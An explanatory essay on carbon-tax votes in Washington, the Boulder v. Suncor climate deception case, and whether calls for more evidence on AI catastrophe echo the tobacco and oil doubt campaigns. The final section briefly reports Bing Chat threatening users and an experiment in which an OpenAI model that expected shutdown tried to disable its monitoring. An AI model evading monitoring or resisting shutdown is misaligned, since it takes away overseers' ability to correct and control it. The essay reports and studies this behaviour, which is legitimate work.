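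Opponents spent $31.6 million and supporters $16.4 million. BP was the largest opposing donor, although it stated on its website that carbon pricing "provides the right incentives for everyone" (Common Dreams, *BP's Blatant Climate Hypocrisy on Show As it "Buys" Vote to Defeat*, 2018). The manager of BP's refinery in the state told a legislator that the company favoured a "well-designed carbon pricing framework" (The Intercept, 2018). BP complained that this proposal exempted several of the state's largest emitters.

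Chevron and ExxonMobil had also endorsed a carbon tax in principle. Both belonged to the Western States Petroleum Association, which helped fund the opposition to Washington's carbon fee, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Oil Companies Spent Record Amounts to Successfully Block WA Carbon Fee*.

A company that wants a carbon price can fairly object to a badly designed one. But voters in 2018 could not test whether BP would support a better version, because no alternative was on the ballot.

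A spokesman for the campaign against the fee called the result a "victory for working families", small businesses and farmers, and described the fee as a "costly, unfair and ineffective energy tax", according to The Stranger. The campaign said little about oil companies' profits. Opponents also sent out flyers listing Latino businesses that supposedly opposed the fee. The Yes campaign said a dozen of these businesses had never agreed to be listed, DeSmog reported.

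The initiative lost by 56.6 to 43.4 per cent. KC Golden of the environmental group 350.org blamed the advertising, saying it was "not hard to buy some confusion with $31 million" (Crosscut, *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time*, 2018).

An earlier vote makes that explanation less certain. In 2016 the same state rejected Initiative 732, a carbon tax that would have started at the same price and returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax. Opponents spent $1.4 million, less than half as much as supporters, yet the initiative lost by a wider margin, with 40.8 per cent in favour. This shows that voters could reject a carbon tax without an expensive campaign against it, although the comparison is imperfect because the two proposals used the revenue differently.

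### Do campaigns change people's minds?

Polls regularly find that most Americans support taxing fossil fuel companies for their carbon, yet both measures failed in a liberal state. To find out why, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor surveyed 3,000 people across the country during the 2018 campaign about the Washington fee and eleven other environmental policies (*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, 2019).

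After the researchers adjusted for ideology and background, support for the fee was 20 percentage points lower in Washington than elsewhere. Washington residents were no less supportive of the other eleven policies, so a general dislike of environmental rules cannot explain the gap, which the researchers call a "campaign effect".

That label covers more than the oil companies' advertisements. People in Washington had heard both sides, had voted on a carbon tax two years earlier and were deciding on a fee they might actually have to pay. But the fee needed only 6.6 more points to win. If the opponents' advertising caused a third of the 20-point gap, it decided the vote, but the study cannot show whether it caused that much.

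Experiments can isolate the effect of a single message because researchers decide at random who sees it. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested two messages on about 2,000 Americans. Some saw a statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing warming, which raised their estimates of that share by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a petition claiming that 31,000 scientists disagreed, which lowered their estimates by about 9 points. When people saw both messages, the effects cancelled out.

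Van der Linden's team also tested warning people before they saw the petition. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the original gain. A more detailed warning, which explained that few of the signatories were climate scientists, preserved about two-thirds.

A larger experiment by Tobia Spampatti and colleagues in 2023 was less encouraging. It tested six ways of warning or preparing people against misleading statements about climate science and policy, with 6,816 participants in 12 countries. The statements weakened people's beliefs and their support for action by up to a third of a standard deviation, and the six methods gave almost no protection.

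These experiments show that misleading messages can shift opinion, at least briefly. They measure answers given minutes after people read a few statements, whereas a real campaign lasts for months and opponents respond to it. The experiments also deal mostly with false or misleading claims. The most effective argument against Kyoto, that China was exempt, was true, so a warning about misinformation would not have countered it.

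### Other reasons for weak climate policy

Carbon limits have costs, and people notice them. Anderson and colleagues put the average direct cost of Washington's tax at $266 per person per year. They inferred from the votes that the average voter placed little value on the tax rebates or green projects offered in return. In an article summarised in UW SMEA's *Why did I-1631 fail?* (2018), three University of Washington scholars similarly argued that people dislike new taxes, especially when they think the benefits will go to others.

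Ideology, measured by how people voted on issues such as gun laws and the minimum wage, accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in support between Washington's precincts. That limits how much of the variation last-minute advertising could explain. But a comparison between precincts can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, such as a television advertisement that lowered support by five points across the state. Years of earlier campaigns may also have shaped what conservatives think of climate policy.

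Countries also have a reason to wait for one another. Suppose it costs $30 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $50 of damage worldwide. The world gains $20 from avoiding it. But a country that would suffer 15 per cent of the damage saves itself only $7.50, so it loses $22.50 by acting alone. Every country could face this problem even if no company lobbied against action. "It's not global" is therefore a serious objection, but it supports a treaty that binds more countries rather than no treaty at all.

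If industry campaigns were the main obstacle, policy should be stronger where the industry is weak. The evidence is mixed. *Efforts to tax carbon in Washington State* (Karceski, 2022) describes Washington as a state with strong demand for climate action and few fossil fuel interests, yet it rejected two carbon taxes. France produces almost no oil or gas, but its government abandoned a planned fuel tax increase in 2018 after mass protests by drivers. By contrast, the European Union introduced cap and trade in 2005 despite industrial opposition and worries about foreign competition.

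The design of a measure also affects who fights it. Meng and Rode calculate that Congress could have improved Waxman-Markey's chances by giving more free permits to carefully chosen companies. Free permits reduce a company's losses, and so its reason to lobby against the bill, without raising the cap on total emissions. But the public gives up revenue, partly to companies that caused the problem.

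In 2021 Washington's legislature passed a similar measure, a cap-and-trade law that gave refineries and other industries exposed to outside competition many of their permits for free. BP supported it, which makes its earlier claim that it wanted a better-designed carbon price more believable. In 2024 the state's voters voted against repealing the law by about 62 to 38 per cent.

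## How have companies answered lawsuits over what they knew and said?

American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies for the cost of damage from warming, arguing that the companies misled the public about their products. ExxonMobil denies deceiving anyone, but the companies have mainly argued in court that states have no power to hear such claims. Judges have therefore spent years deciding which court and which law should govern the cases, and very little time examining what the companies knew.

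On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court heard *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, the case that may settle this. The Court had not ruled by early December. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

### What Boulder claims

In April 2018, the city of Boulder, Boulder County and San Miguel County sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company with a refinery in Colorado. San Miguel County's part of the case is now on hold in a Denver court, according to the City of Boulder's *Colorado Supreme Court Advances Historic Boulder Climate Accountability Case*. The local governments allege that the companies hid and misrepresented the dangers of fossil fuels while continuing to sell them, and that the resulting wildfires and extreme weather have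 cost their residents money. They are seeking compensation rather than limits on emissions.

They rely mainly on tort law, the part of state law that lets people recover money for civil wrongs. The table shows roughly what each claim requires and how a state trial judge ruled in June 2024. The rulings come from the case history in the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*.

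| Claim | What Boulder must show | Ruling in June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares | Can proceed |
| Private nuisance | Unreasonable interference with the use of Boulder's own land | Can proceed |
| Trespass | The companies caused something, such as floodwater, to enter that land | Can proceed |
| Civil conspiracy | The companies agreed with others to commit such a wrong | Can proceed |
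| Unjust enrichment | The companies kept profits they made at Boulder's expense | Can proceed, because the companies had not argued separately against it |
| Consumer protection | The companies deceived buyers, contrary to a Colorado statute | Dismissed, with permission to try again |

Boulder lost the claim that dealt most directly with what the companies said. The judge found that Boulder had sued too late, because the misleading statements it specified were more than four years old by then, and that it had not given the detail courts require in accusations of fraud. In the remaining claims, deception is part of Boulder's explanation of how the companies caused harm, so the companies can more easily argue that the case is really about emissions.

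### Five years over which court

The companies moved the case from state to federal court, where they hoped to show that federal law governed it. A federal judge sent it back in 2019, and the federal appeals court for Colorado agreed in 2020. In May 2021 the Supreme Court set that decision aside because the appeals court had reviewed only one of the companies' grounds for moving the case. The Supreme Court had just ruled, in a similar case from Baltimore, that appeals courts could review all such grounds. The appeals court then considered the others and reached the same result in February 2022. In April 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, turning away appeals in 11 climate cases on the same day.

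The companies had a serious legal argument and won a point at the Supreme Court, so this was more than a stalling tactic. In 2021 another appeals court also upheld the dismissal of New York City's climate suit, ruling that federal law displaced the city's claims. But the delay helped the companies whatever their reasons. Any Exxon manager who read the climate memos of 1982 is now elderly or dead, and a state judge did not hear the companies' motions to dismiss Boulder's case until February 2024, nearly six years after it began.

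The June 2024 ruling did not test the evidence either. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and can question the other's witnesses under oath, normally begins in earnest after that. The companies instead went to the Colorado Supreme Court, which ruled 5 to 2 for Boulder in May 2025. It was only the second state supreme court to let such a case go ahead, according to Reuters' *Colorado top court allows Boulder to sue Exxon, Suncor over climate change* (2025). The companies then appealed to the US Supreme Court.

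### Does federal law block the claims?

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the law of a lower one. The companies make two preemption arguments, one based on the Constitution and one based on the Clean Air Act.

Federal judges once developed their own law for pollution that crossed state lines, so that no state could impose its rules on another. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced this judge-made law for carbon dioxide from power plants. The Colorado Supreme Court concluded that the judge-made law no longer exists and so cannot block Boulder's claims. The companies reply that the reason for that law still exists, because the structure of the Constitution prevents Colorado from applying its own law to conduct in other states.

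Several justices were unconvinced. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported this rule. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people can often sue at home over harm that began elsewhere. A carmaker in Michigan, for example, can face a Colorado jury over faulty brakes. Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution.

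The companies' argument from the Clean Air Act is narrower: they say Congress gave the EPA control of emissions that cross state borders, leaving no room for state law. Boulder answers that the Act regulates emissions, not marketing. William Reilly and Gina McCarthy, who ran the EPA under a Republican and a Democratic president, support Boulder's view in a brief to the Court. They add that the Act expressly preserves a role for the states.

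Drugmand (2026), in *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court*, describes a "glaring" contradiction. When the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, it said the Clean Air Act gave it no power to limit greenhouse gases, yet the Trump administration told the Supreme Court that the same Act blocks Boulder's suit. If both positions prevail, neither federal regulators nor state courts can act. The contradiction is mostly the administration's, since the API wanted the EPA to keep some authority over emissions, which is consistent with the companies' argument in court.

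Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was "about deception and about producers", not emissions. Justice Kagan noticed a difficulty with this, because Boulder still needs emissions to connect what the companies said to damage such as burned houses.

### Free speech and causation

The companies also argue that the First Amendment protects their statements as part of a political debate. The trial judge rejected this argument, and in the tobacco litigation a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. But political speech is hard to separate from fraud in cases such as Mobil's 1997 advertorial, in which the company called the science too uncertain to justify a plan of action. Mobil was arguing about a treaty, which is political speech, but it was also making a factual claim about the effects of its own product. Boulder would have a stronger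 case if it could show that the people who approved such statements knew they were misleading.

Companies also object that nobody can trace the harm to one seller. The trial judge found Boulder's account of causation adequate for the case to proceed, but Boulder would still have to prove it. In December 2021 a wildfire destroyed roughly 1,000 buildings in Boulder County. To hold ExxonMobil responsible for part of a loss like that, a court would need evidence of how much warming had contributed to the loss and how much the company had contributed to warming.

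It matters here whether the wrong is selling fuel or deceiving people about it. Suppose warming has cost a county $100 million, and one company's fuel has produced 2 per cent of all human emissions. (These figures are invented.)

- If the wrong is selling the fuel, the company's proportional share is $2 million.
- If the wrong is deceiving customers, and honest statements would have reduced its sales by a tenth, its share is $200,000.
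- If the deception also delayed climate policy and raised the whole world's emissions by 1 per cent, its share is about $1 million.

Courts do not always divide damages in proportion, so a company could owe more than this. The third version suits a deception case best, but it is the hardest to prove because nobody has established how much the industry's campaigns changed policy.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested that the companies' constitutional objection was close to a question of causation, which a state court could settle by hearing evidence.

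### How the Supreme Court could rule

Only eight justices heard the case because Samuel Alito, who owns shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips, withdrew a week before the argument. The Trump administration argued on the companies' side, although in 2023 the Biden administration had urged the Court to leave the case in state court. Twenty-six states, including Alabama and West Virginia, and 74 members of Congress also backed the companies, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Board of County Commissioners of Boulder County v. Suncor Energy (U.S.A.), Inc*.

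If the Court accepts the constitutional argument, its ruling would probably end most of the pending cases and might weaken suits over other harms that cross state lines, such as plastic pollution. A ruling based only on the Clean Air Act would probably end the climate cases too, but it would affect other industries less, and Congress could reverse it by changing the Act.

The Court could also decide that it is too early to rule. It can usually review a state case only after a final judgment, and Boulder has not had a trial. Jackson and the conservative Clarence Thomas raised this problem. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, said that dozens of suits seeking billions of dollars made the question urgent, but conceded that his clients' only harm so far was their legal fees. If the Court dismissed the appeal or split four to four, Boulder's case would continue in Colorado. A tie would not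 bind courts in other states.

At the hearing, the justices seemed reluctant to say that the Constitution forbids these suits but also questioned whether the suits could succeed, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*. Their questions do not reliably predict their votes.

### A shield from Congress

Republicans in Congress have proposed ending the cases regardless of what the Supreme Court decides. In April 2026 Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a bill to create a liability shield, which protects companies from lawsuits over a given kind of harm. The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a session on the bill for 16 September, less than three weeks before the Supreme Court argument, according to *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday* by the Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns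 for the lawsuits. Some politicians have also proposed limits on AI companies' liability.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Climate Shakedowns Act of 2026* (2026) would bar anyone from suing an energy company in any American court for harm resulting "directly or indirectly from climate change". Judges would have to dismiss pending cases immediately. The ban covers suits over "alleged misrepresentation, alleged failure to warn, or any other speech", so companies would no longer need to persuade a judge that a deception case is really about emissions. The sponsors also included a finding that attempts to attribute local floods or wildfires to energy companies "lack scientific credibility", so Congress would be settling a factual dispute that trials are meant to test.

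Mother Jones' *GOP Lawmakers Are Pushing “Alarming” Bills to Shield Big Oil* (2026) compares the climate bill to a 2005 law that has blocked most suits against gun makers over shootings. The gun law has an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on how they sell or market their products. The climate bill has no exceptions, but it protects only businesses that produce, transport or sell fuel. It defines "trade association" but gives such groups no separate protection, so it is less clear whether the bill would cover a suit against the API.

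The bill would also void climate superfund laws, under which a state charges fossil fuel companies for damage from past emissions whether or not they deceived anyone. Vermont and New York have passed such laws, and New York's would collect $75 billion over 25 years. In a statement from Rep. Harriet Hageman's office, the heads of the API and the refiners' association thanked the sponsors and objected to penalties for "lawfully meeting consumer demand." That objection is reasonable against a superfund law, because selling oil was legal, but weak against a deception suit, which depends on proving that a company acted unlawfully.

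The industry's supporters have also tried to block these lawsuits. In 2025, 16 Republican attorneys general asked for a federal liability shield, and lawmakers in several states have introduced bills for similar protection, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Republican lawmakers introduce bills to put Big Oil above the law* (2026). The federal government sued Michigan and Hawaii to stop them from suing oil companies, but courts dismissed both cases, according to Sierra Club's *Republicans in Congress Push “Climate Shakedown” Bill That Permanently Shields Big Oil*.

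### What the tobacco trial established

Kagan told Shanmugam that Boulder's suit seemed to follow "the old 1990s tobacco suits" that states and local governments had brought. Shanmugam replied that the two were different, but Kagan said she was still "waiting to see the distinction" (Sanders, 2026, *The Supreme Court justices weren't buying some of Big Oil's arguments*). The states' tobacco suits ended in settlements that produced money and documents but no judgment on whether the companies had committed fraud.

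That judgment came in a separate case, which the US Justice Department brought against the cigarette makers in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime. In 2006, after discovery and a full trial, Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had knowingly run a joint scheme to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes.

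Boulder has not had the chance to prove anything similar. It could use the internal documents already public, but it would still have to connect them to the officers who approved particular advertisements, and ExxonMobil could call witnesses to explain the documents.

ExxonMobil won a climate case at trial in 2019, when a New York judge ruled that the state had failed to prove the company misled investors about how it accounted for future climate rules. The judge stressed that the case concerned securities fraud, not responsibility for warming.

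Boulder wants compensation, so it also has to prove that any lies by ExxonMobil contributed to its losses. The Justice Department did not have to prove such a link in the tobacco case. Kessler could find a fraudulent scheme without deciding whether it had made any particular smoker ill. She ordered the tobacco companies to publish corrections and stop using terms such as "low tar", but did not order them to pay damages.

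## Is the demand for more evidence of AI catastrophe a repeat of the doubt campaign?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, for example if a chatbot helped someone with little training make a biological weapon. It could also happen if an AI system pursued goals its makers never intended and resisted their attempts to correct it or shut it down. No such catastrophe has occurred, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Some people therefore want stronger evidence before governments restrict AI companies. Critics compare this demand to the way tobacco and oil companies kept calling for more research after scientists had reached a consensus.

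### A forecast from 2018

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), foresaw this dispute in two 2018 papers on superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. In the first, which GCRI's *October Newsletter* describes as a study of scepticism as a political tool, he asked whether companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. In the second, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, he warned that disinformation campaigns "could be funded at a large scale", because AI was becoming important to profits and because other industries had run such campaigns since the 1950s.

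Baum saw only hints of this behaviour from AI companies at the time. He also thought they might do the opposite and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as other companies greenwash.

The heads of leading AI companies now warn of catastrophe in public, though that does not show why they do it. The industry has spent its political money mainly on lobbying and super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and not on denying that superintelligence is possible. The argument that most resembles the old doubt campaigns is the more modest one that governments should wait for better evidence.

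### The case against waiting

The computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policy needs evidence but argue that demanding too much of it protects the industry. Their argument has four steps:

1. The available evidence about AI's dangers is skewed.
2. The companies that would face regulation carry out or fund much of the research.
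3. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect some dangers, and gives companies a respectable reason for delay.
4. Governments should start with rules that produce evidence.

The evidence is skewed partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Testers can easily count how often a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but they may miss subtler prejudice in the words it associates with different people.

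Past safety can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-four chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about 7.5 per cent of the time (0.75⁹), so a short run of successes is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The evidence is even weaker for AI, because each new model differs from the last.

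The second step relies on figures about money and jobs. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 per cent of AI faculty, and 97 per cent of those working on ethics, had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. It also cites a finding that papers written entirely by industry authors are about 73 per cent more likely to be highly cited than papers written entirely by academics.

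These figures show how close the two groups are, but they do not show bias. An old grant counts the same as a current job, and companies may attract more citations because they have the computing power for experiments that universities cannot afford. Companies may also have funded people who already agreed with them, as may have happened with the think tanks Justin Farrell studied.

Companies' control over access to their models is a better reason for concern. Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself, and even a public test can mislead. Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking and then released a different version.

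The fourth step depends on the distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as an ingredient ban limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must report, as nutrition labeling rules govern what a food company must disclose. Casper and his co-authors accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules reduce the ignorance. They list 15 goals, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

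Companies also have a legal reason not to look for dangers. Lawyers commonly advise them to be careful about what they write, because an opponent may use it in court. Historians know what Exxon's managers heard about warming in 1982 because M. B. Glaser sent them a written primer. An AI company that never writes down its worries leaves no such record, so Casper and colleagues want to require written risk assessments.

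They probably underestimate how strongly companies would resist. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out risk assessments. But one of the 15 goals would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its rivals, which could expose the company to expensive lawsuits.

Their list also includes few restrictions that would be costly for companies. A company could accept nearly all of the list and still oppose any limit on what it builds, much as ExxonMobil publishes an annual climate report while planning to raise output.

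### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, report incidents and be able to shut their models down. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of harms such as mass casualties, and let the state's attorney general sue.

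Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Most of the bill consisted of process rules, such as audits and incident reports. Lofgren's objection hardly applies to these, because they are ways of finding out whether a danger exists. Her objection is stronger against the ban on releasing certain models, because a developer would have had to judge whether a risk was unreasonable when nobody had an accepted way to measure it.

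Newsom's position was also more moderate than a demand for proof of harm. In his veto message he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by cost, when a cheaper model used in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. Casper and his co-authors agree that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, but think governments may have nothing better until they have agencies that can evaluate models themselves.

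### The same words in 1965, 1990 and 2024

Casper and his co-authors invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from the AI debate and which from the defence of tobacco and fossil fuels. They remove the name of the product or policy from two of the quotations and give the answers in a footnote.

| Year | Speaker | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco | "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" |
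| 1990 | Fred Singer, arguing against climate action | The scientific base is "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time" |
| 2024 | Lofgren and colleagues, on SB 1047 | The bill has a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" |

The quotations come from different stages of scientific knowledge, though they sound alike. The doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Singer wrote five years before the IPCC attributed warming to people, so his point about uncertainty was easier to defend. In 2024 researchers had no agreed estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Readers who don't know which product a quotation is about can't tell how much evidence already existed, so they can't judge whether it was reasonable to call for more.

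The comparison shows that politicians can use a familiar argument for delay without borrowing it from anyone. It does not show that Lofgren was insincere or wrong. Casper and his co-authors themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotations taken out of context.

### The case for a high standard

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" to justify policies that commit governments heavily. They proposed four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much each adds to existing dangers, a list of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to future conditions.

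Casper and colleagues call these milestones impossible to disagree with and too vague to use. They also point out that five of the 17 authors did not disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify them.

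The failure to disclose was a fault, because readers of a policy article should know who might profit from its advice. But it is weak evidence of a doubt campaign. Twelve of the authors are not accused of it, and the article called for a registry, incident reporting and testing, which a company trying to keep regulators ignorant would not want. Casper and his co-authors also thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them.

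Bommasani makes a fuller case in a report that Newsom requested from three academics after his veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept simulations, historical comparisons and theory as evidence, rather than requiring anyone to wait for observed harm. They note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive damage. They also cite the "evidence dilemma" described by an international panel of AI experts, in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act early but may find it is too late if they wait.

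They recommend focusing on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Suppose an amateur has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen with a search engine and a 3 in 10,000 chance with a chatbot. The added risk is then 2 in 10,000 per attempt. But if the chatbot also leads more people to try, raising attempts from 100 to 1,000, expected successes rise thirtyfold, from 0.01 to 0.3. A fair test of marginal risk has to count the extra attempts.

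People draw opposite conclusions from this idea. Bommasani and his co-authors treat gaps in the evidence as a reason to require more disclosure and testing. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks". Waiting for that understanding is reasonable only if someone can acquire it, and AI companies hold much of the information needed.

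### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events, as car insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes. Neither method works for human extinction by AI, which has no precedent and no accepted theory. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting an event that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on such a judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

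This argument also limits what sceptics can say, since someone who can't estimate a probability can't show that it is negligible. Whether the number matters depends on how much a policy costs. A simple calculation gives the probability of catastrophe above which a measure is worth its price:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (share of the danger it removes × loss in a catastrophe)

As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. A testing scheme that costs $100 million and removes 1 per cent of the danger is worth it if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. A pause that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the danger is worth it only if the chance is above 10 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should both support the testing scheme, but they will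 disagree about the pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against burdensome limits that depend on a particular estimate, but much weaker against rules that produce evidence and impose little burden. The formula also assumes that a measure reduces the danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for some proposals, such as restricting powerful AI to a few developers.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new, superintelligent species. In November 2026 they and Bommasani founded the research organisation STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change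 much more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects.

They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and want to measure progress towards it. They also want to make society more resilient to harm from AI, because they expect powerful models to be widely available whatever developers do. They criticise AI executives and some of the industry's strongest opponents for assuming that a superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle. These views have little in common with denial, since governments that accepted them would have a good deal to do.

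### Telling a sincere sceptic from a paid one

Some writers treat scepticism itself as the problem. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed dozens of objections to AI risk and compared their effect to that of climate denial. He also argued that AI researchers have an obvious conflict of interest, because regulation could threaten their salaries, funding and share options.

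But the consensus that Yampolskiy says sceptics reject is that of the AI safety community, whose members mostly take the danger seriously already. Climate scientists reached theirs across many fields, and it is based on measurements that anyone can check. Yampolskiy partly concedes this difference, since he reserves "denial" mainly for people who dismiss harms from existing systems and calls doubt about superintelligence "skepticism" because the evidence is weaker. Morris (2026), in *VET*, similarly treats AI "denial" and AI "normalcy" as separate narratives.

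A paid sceptic may be right and an unpaid one may be useful to the industry, so a sceptic's behaviour tells us more than their funding:

- Do they say what evidence would change their mind?
- Do they support rules that would produce that evidence?
- Do they apply the same standard to claims that AI will bring huge benefits or that regulation will destroy jobs?
- Do they say the same things in private as in public?

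The Global Climate Coalition failed the last test when it left its own advisers' criticism of the sceptics out of its primer. Outsiders can't yet apply that test to AI companies, because few of their internal documents are public.

Kapoor and Narayanan do well on the second test. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) joined people who expect superhuman AI very soon in supporting transparency from developers, independent audits and measures to stop AI from improving itself unmonitored. A company that called the danger unproven while opposing outside testing would fail, because it would be asking for evidence while trying to stop outsiders from collecting it.

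### The lesson California drew from the oil industry

Bommasani, Singer and their co-authors use the oil industry to argue that outsiders should assess AI companies' risks. In their account, oil companies accurately predicted warming in private while stressing uncertainty in public. In 1980, for example, the API published the booklet *Two Energy Futures*, which promoted more fossil fuel use and misrepresented what prominent scientists thought. Six months earlier, John Laurmann had warned the API's own task force of catastrophic effects. The researchers argue that independent assessment could have given governments the evidence to act sooner. They also cite the oil companies' climate models as proof that a simulation can be useful before anyone observes the harm.

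The paper overstates the case in places. It calls the companies' internal evidence "conclusive", although Exxon's 1982 primer expressed considerable uncertainty. It also says that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled warming with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the shares of projections that passed a test, not the accuracy of each projection.

The larger difficulty is that the US government had independent scientific advice about warming from 1965 onwards and still did little for years.

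The recommendation is better supported by what is different about AI. Anyone could measure carbon dioxide in the air, but only a developer can examine its unreleased models. The California report cites a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society. Bommasani and his co-authors also say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the oil and tobacco companies' motives.

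California then adopted a transparency law, SB 53, in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called such laws the right place to start, because they give lawmakers evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expected powerful AI within a year or two, which would leave little time for those rules. A policy of gathering evidence first can therefore delay regulation even when everyone involved is sincere, unless lawmakers decide in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules.

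### What evidence do companies give regulators?

Companies that want policy based on evidence might be expected to supply evidence themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 AI consultations by US federal agencies. It used software to extract the sources each comment cited and compared comments of equal length.

Businesses typically cited about four sources per comment, universities nearly ten, and civil society groups just over nine. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual companies, which suggests that companies leave the more formal arguments to their trade associations.

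The researchers conclude that this record "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Their data do not establish that, because "business" covers every kind of company that commented, and the companies that cited little may not be the ones that demanded evidence. The researchers also counted citations without judging their quality, and many of the websites businesses cited could have contained technical reports.

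They had expected companies to cite their own work more than others did, as the food industry does in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference. They also found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information through public comments alone. Companies can still influence regulators through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

### Are the harms still hypothetical?

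Lofgren and her colleagues called the risks hypothetical in August 2024. By June 2025 the California report cited a growing number of laboratory results. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. In one experiment an earlier OpenAI model, led to believe it would be shut down, tried to disable its monitoring 5 per cent of the time. Testers had set up that situation deliberately, so the result showed that the model could act this way but not how often it would in ordinary use.

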